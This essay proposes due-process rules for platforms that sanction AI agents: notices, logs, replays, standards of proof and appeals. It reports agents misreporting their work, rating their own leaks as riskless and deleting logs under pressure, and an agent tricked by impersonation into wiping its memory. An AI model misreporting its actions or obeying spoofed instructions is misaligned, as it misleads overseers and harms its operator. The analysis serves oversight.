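The platform-to-business rules may not last. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing them, partly because the Digital Services Act had made some of them redundant, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) describes a compromise that would keep some of the provisions. The rules were still in force in late October 2026. The Council had just agreed its negotiating position, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). It still had to negotiate with the Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

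Even if all these rules stay in force, they fit AI agents badly. The rights belong to the person or company that uses the platform, so an operator could rely on them but its agent couldn't. Articles 17 and 20 cover restrictions imposed because of information that a user provided, such as an illegal post. The importer accused the haulier's agent of copying data, which is a different kind of offence. The platform-to-business rules wouldn't help the haulier or the shopping agent's operator, because the haulier serves other businesses and the shopping agent buys rather than sells. They would probably both have to rely on their contracts with the platform.

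### Notice and a chance to answer

A useful notice describes an event that the operator can check. "Your agent broke our data policy" gives the haulier almost nothing to answer. If the notice read "Your agent copied 4,000 customer addresses to this server at 2:00 a.m., and we found no permission for it," the haulier would know to check its backup contract. The notice should also include the relevant log entries, the rule at issue, and the length of the restriction.

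The notice should go to the operator as well as the agent. In case 8 of the trial by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the deception in their existing channel because the account still had the researcher's permanent ID. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent believed it and followed instructions to delete its memory, settings and conversation records. Someone posing as a platform's investigator might be able to get an agent to do the same, or to confess. An agent should therefore discuss an accusation only through a channel that its operator has verified.

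An agent could answer the notice within seconds, but the deadline has to suit a person at the haulier, who may need a day to find the contract and decide whether to disclose it. If nobody answers, the platform should decide on the evidence it has and not treat silence as an admission, since the notice may have gone to an agent that the platform had shut down.

### An agent that kept conceding

In Case 7 of the same trial, an accused agent defended itself badly. The agent, Ash, had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in a public channel. The complaint was justified, but Alex was also testing how far the agent would go out of guilt, and dismissed each concession to get a larger one.

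Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. It showed Alex the full document and deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory and daily logs. It offered to delete its entire memory file, but withdrew the offer as disproportionate. When Alex told it to leave the server, it agreed and refused to respond to other users. It said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but still answered whenever someone new wrote to it.

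After more than an hour of this, Ash's owner told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash replied, "Understood. I'll stay."

Alex's original complaint justified removing the name and perhaps apologizing. Nobody had learned anything new about the document since then, so Ash's later concessions weren't evidence of a worse offence. A platform that based the penalty on what the accused was willing to accept would have removed Ash from the server for something a small edit could have fixed.

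Ash also lacked the authority to agree to leave. Leaving would have deprived its owner of an agent and other people of its help, and none of them had been consulted. A platform should therefore not accept an agent's consent to a serious sanction until its operator confirms it. But the operator's word shouldn't end the case either. Ash's owner ended the pressure with one message, and an owner could just as easily send one to protect a guilty agent.

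Ash also deleted part of its own logs at its accuser's demand. In a disputed case, those entries might have cleared it. After an accusation, the platform should preserve the logs where neither the accused nor the accuser can change them.

### What an agent's testimony is worth

Ash conceded too much, but it had done what Alex first complained about. In the AI Village contest, GPT-5 apologized after the other agents voted it out for sabotage it hadn't committed. A judge that didn't know the facts might have taken the apology for a confession.

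Agents also excuse their own behavior. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of its own leak at zero. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed they had not. These agents may have been mistaken rather than dishonest, but their accounts were still unreliable.

An agent's true statement can sound like a lie. Ash told Alex that "the record is gone", then acknowledged in a private conversation that it knew who Alex was. It had deleted the names from its files but could still read them in the text of the current session. Its assurance had been misleading, and its explanation was accurate but looked evasive. A judge that relied on how consistent Ash sounded would probably have believed it less the more it explained.

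The strength of a confession as evidence depends on how often innocent agents confess. Suppose guilty agents confess 60% of the time, while innocent agents confess 3% of the time when the platform asks a neutral question and 30% of the time under pressure like Alex's. An agent that the example monitor has flagged has a 16% probability of guilt before it says anything. The table shows the probability after each answer.

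| Questioning | After a confession | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 79% | 7% |
| Under pressure | 28% | 10% |

These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for agents accused of misconduct. But they show that pressure can produce more confessions while making each one nearly useless as evidence. The platform should ask the agent what happened and why, without suggesting an answer or offering leniency for admitting guilt.

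The most useful part of a flagged agent's answer is usually something the platform can check. An answer like "I was making the nightly backup, and the contract is in this folder" can settle the case even if nobody trusts the agent, while "I didn't steal anything" barely changes the probability of guilt. This is the best reason to hear an agent whose word is unreliable. It applies to guilty agents too, since they may reveal who gave them the instructions.

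### Logs and replays

An agent's log can show what it read just before it acted. For example, the haulier's agent might have received an instruction at 1:59 to make a backup and begun copying at 2:00. If nobody has altered the log, it is much better evidence than the agent's later explanation.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations whose agents share a platform keep a tamper-evident log, in which each organisation cryptographically signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature shows that the organisation vouched for the record at the time, though not that the recorded action happened. The haulier therefore couldn't replace its record unnoticed after hearing the accusation.

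Replays can test the accused agent's explanation as well as a reporter's motive. If the haulier's agent copies the addresses in all ten replays with the backup instruction and in none of ten without it, the instruction almost certainly caused the copying. Replays are weaker evidence that an agent would never do something. An agent that behaves well in all ten replays could still misbehave up to about 26% of the time (at 95% confidence). Replays also require a copy of the agent's memory, tools and instructions from before the event.

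Access to this evidence can expose the customers' data and trade secrets that logs contain. The importer might accuse the haulier partly to see the haulier's contracts. The haulier should be able to show such documents to the decider without showing them to the importer. The decider should still tell the importer what kind of document settled the case, so that the importer doesn't repeat the mistake.

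### Copies that share a record

The haulier runs six copies of the same agent. If one breaks a rule, the platform has to decide whether the other five should share the blame.

Anderson gives a reason to suspect all six copies. The agents' attack on Hugging Face suggests that when one copy starts to misbehave in a situation, others in the same situation are likely to follow. If the haulier's instructions caused the offence, all six copies have the same fault. But if one copy read a malicious message, the others may be harmless until they read it too. A copy of the same underlying model at another company, with different instructions, is probably a different case.

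The platform can therefore take precautions against every copy that may share the cause, such as checking whether the other five received the message, but it should record a violation against a copy only if that copy committed one. If the backup contract clears one of the six agents, it also clears the others that made the same backup, so the haulier shouldn't have to defend each of them separately.

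The record also has to follow the operator, as a reporter's reputation does, because the operator could otherwise delete the flagged copy and start another. On Moltbook, security researchers could identify only around 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of innocent agents, an owner with 88 agents would have about four flagged even if all of them behaved perfectly. The platform should therefore count only confirmed violations and compare them with the number of agents the operator runs.

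### The decider and the standard of proof

Neither the reporter, a competitor of the accused, nor the monitor that raised the flag should decide the case. Anderson argues that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families, because copies can fail in the same way. The same reasoning applies to a model acting as judge, which also has its own biases. A platform that competes with the accused, for example by running its own shopping agent, should send serious cases to someone outside the company.

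The decider also needs a standard of proof. A higher standard protects innocent agents but lets more guilty ones go free, so it should rise with the harm a wrongful sanction would do. By the same reasoning as for temporary restrictions, the platform should sanction an agent only if the probability of guilt is above k / (k + 1), where k is how many times worse it is to sanction an innocent agent than to spare a guilty one.

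The next table applies this rule with invented values of k. The last column shows how many times more likely the evidence beyond the monitor's flag must be if the agent is guilty than if it is innocent.

| Sanction | k | Probability of guilt required | Strength of additional evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| One-month suspension | 4 | 80% | 21 |
| Permanent removal | 19 | 95% | 99 |

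A second monitor with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes would provide evidence with a strength of 19. This is enough for a warning, slightly too weak for a suspension, and far too weak for removal. Removal would usually require more definite evidence, such as a log entry that the operator can't explain.

The standard for removing an agent can be much higher than the standard for temporarily restricting it, because removing an agent that already can't open customers' records prevents little additional theft. The main objection to a 95% standard for removal is that a platform would have to keep an agent that is 90% likely to be a thief, but the platform can still limit what that agent does.

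### Whether the accused should know who reported it

An operator that knows who reported its agent can point out that the reporter is a competitor, has a history of false reports, or couldn't have seen what it described. But the operator can also retaliate by refusing to work with the reporter's operator or by filing reports in return. Fear of retaliation would deter some honest reporters, as it deterred eBay buyers from leaving negative feedback.

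A platform can avoid much of this conflict by disclosing the evidence separately from the reporter's name. The haulier needs to see what the report alleged and the log entries it cited, while the decider also needs to know who filed it and what they stood to gain. The platform could tell the haulier that the reporter is a competitor without naming it, although with only five carriers on the platform, the haulier might guess which one.

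How much the accuser's name matters depends on the evidence. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted written procedures partly because disability cases relied on medical reports, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. An accusation that rests on the platform's own log is like a disability case, because the haulier can challenge the log without knowing who pointed it out. If the only evidence is another agent's claim to have seen a theft, the haulier can't properly answer without testing that agent's account.

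In such a case, the platform could pass the haulier's questions to the reporter and return the answers without naming the reporter. If the answers would reveal who the reporter is and its operator doesn't consent, the platform should keep the report as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't remove anyone because of it. Some guilty agents would escape removal, but otherwise the importer could destroy a competitor's business with a story that nobody can test.

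### Appeal and restoration

A person who didn't make the original decision should hear appeals against serious sanctions. That person needs enough time to read the log and the authority to overturn the decision. A different model could handle appeals against warnings if people check a random sample of its decisions.

An appeal also needs a deadline. Eldridge would have waited more than a year for a final decision, and few small hauliers could survive that long without bookings. If the platform misses its deadline, it should lift the sanction unless it has verified evidence of a continuing danger. Otherwise it could make a weak decision permanent by never reviewing it.

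If the agent wins, the platform should return its login and data, and remove the accusation from its reputation score and from the records of the other copies. It should also tell everyone who received the accusation that it was wrong.

The last step is difficult once the accusation has left the platform. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar problem with digital credentials, which agents can use to prove who they are. Without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. So current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly, but this works poorly for long-running agents.

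A platform could attach a case number to each accusation it shares and make the accusation expire after, say, seven days unless the recipient confirms that it still stands. An agent that missed a correction would then still stop relying on the accusation. The expiry wouldn't affect versions that agents had repeated in their own words, so the platform should share as little as possible before it has decided the case.

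Outside a single platform, there may be nobody to hear an appeal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* discusses Project NANDA, an MIT initiative to build a shared registry in which many organisations contribute to agents' reputations. Because the scores would come from agents' reports about each other, rivals could collude to distort them, and no single operator would be responsible for their accuracy. A haulier with a false theft on its record could ask each contributor to correct it, but none would have to. The organisations that build such a registry should therefore agree on who can correct a score before they let anyone use it to turn an agent away.
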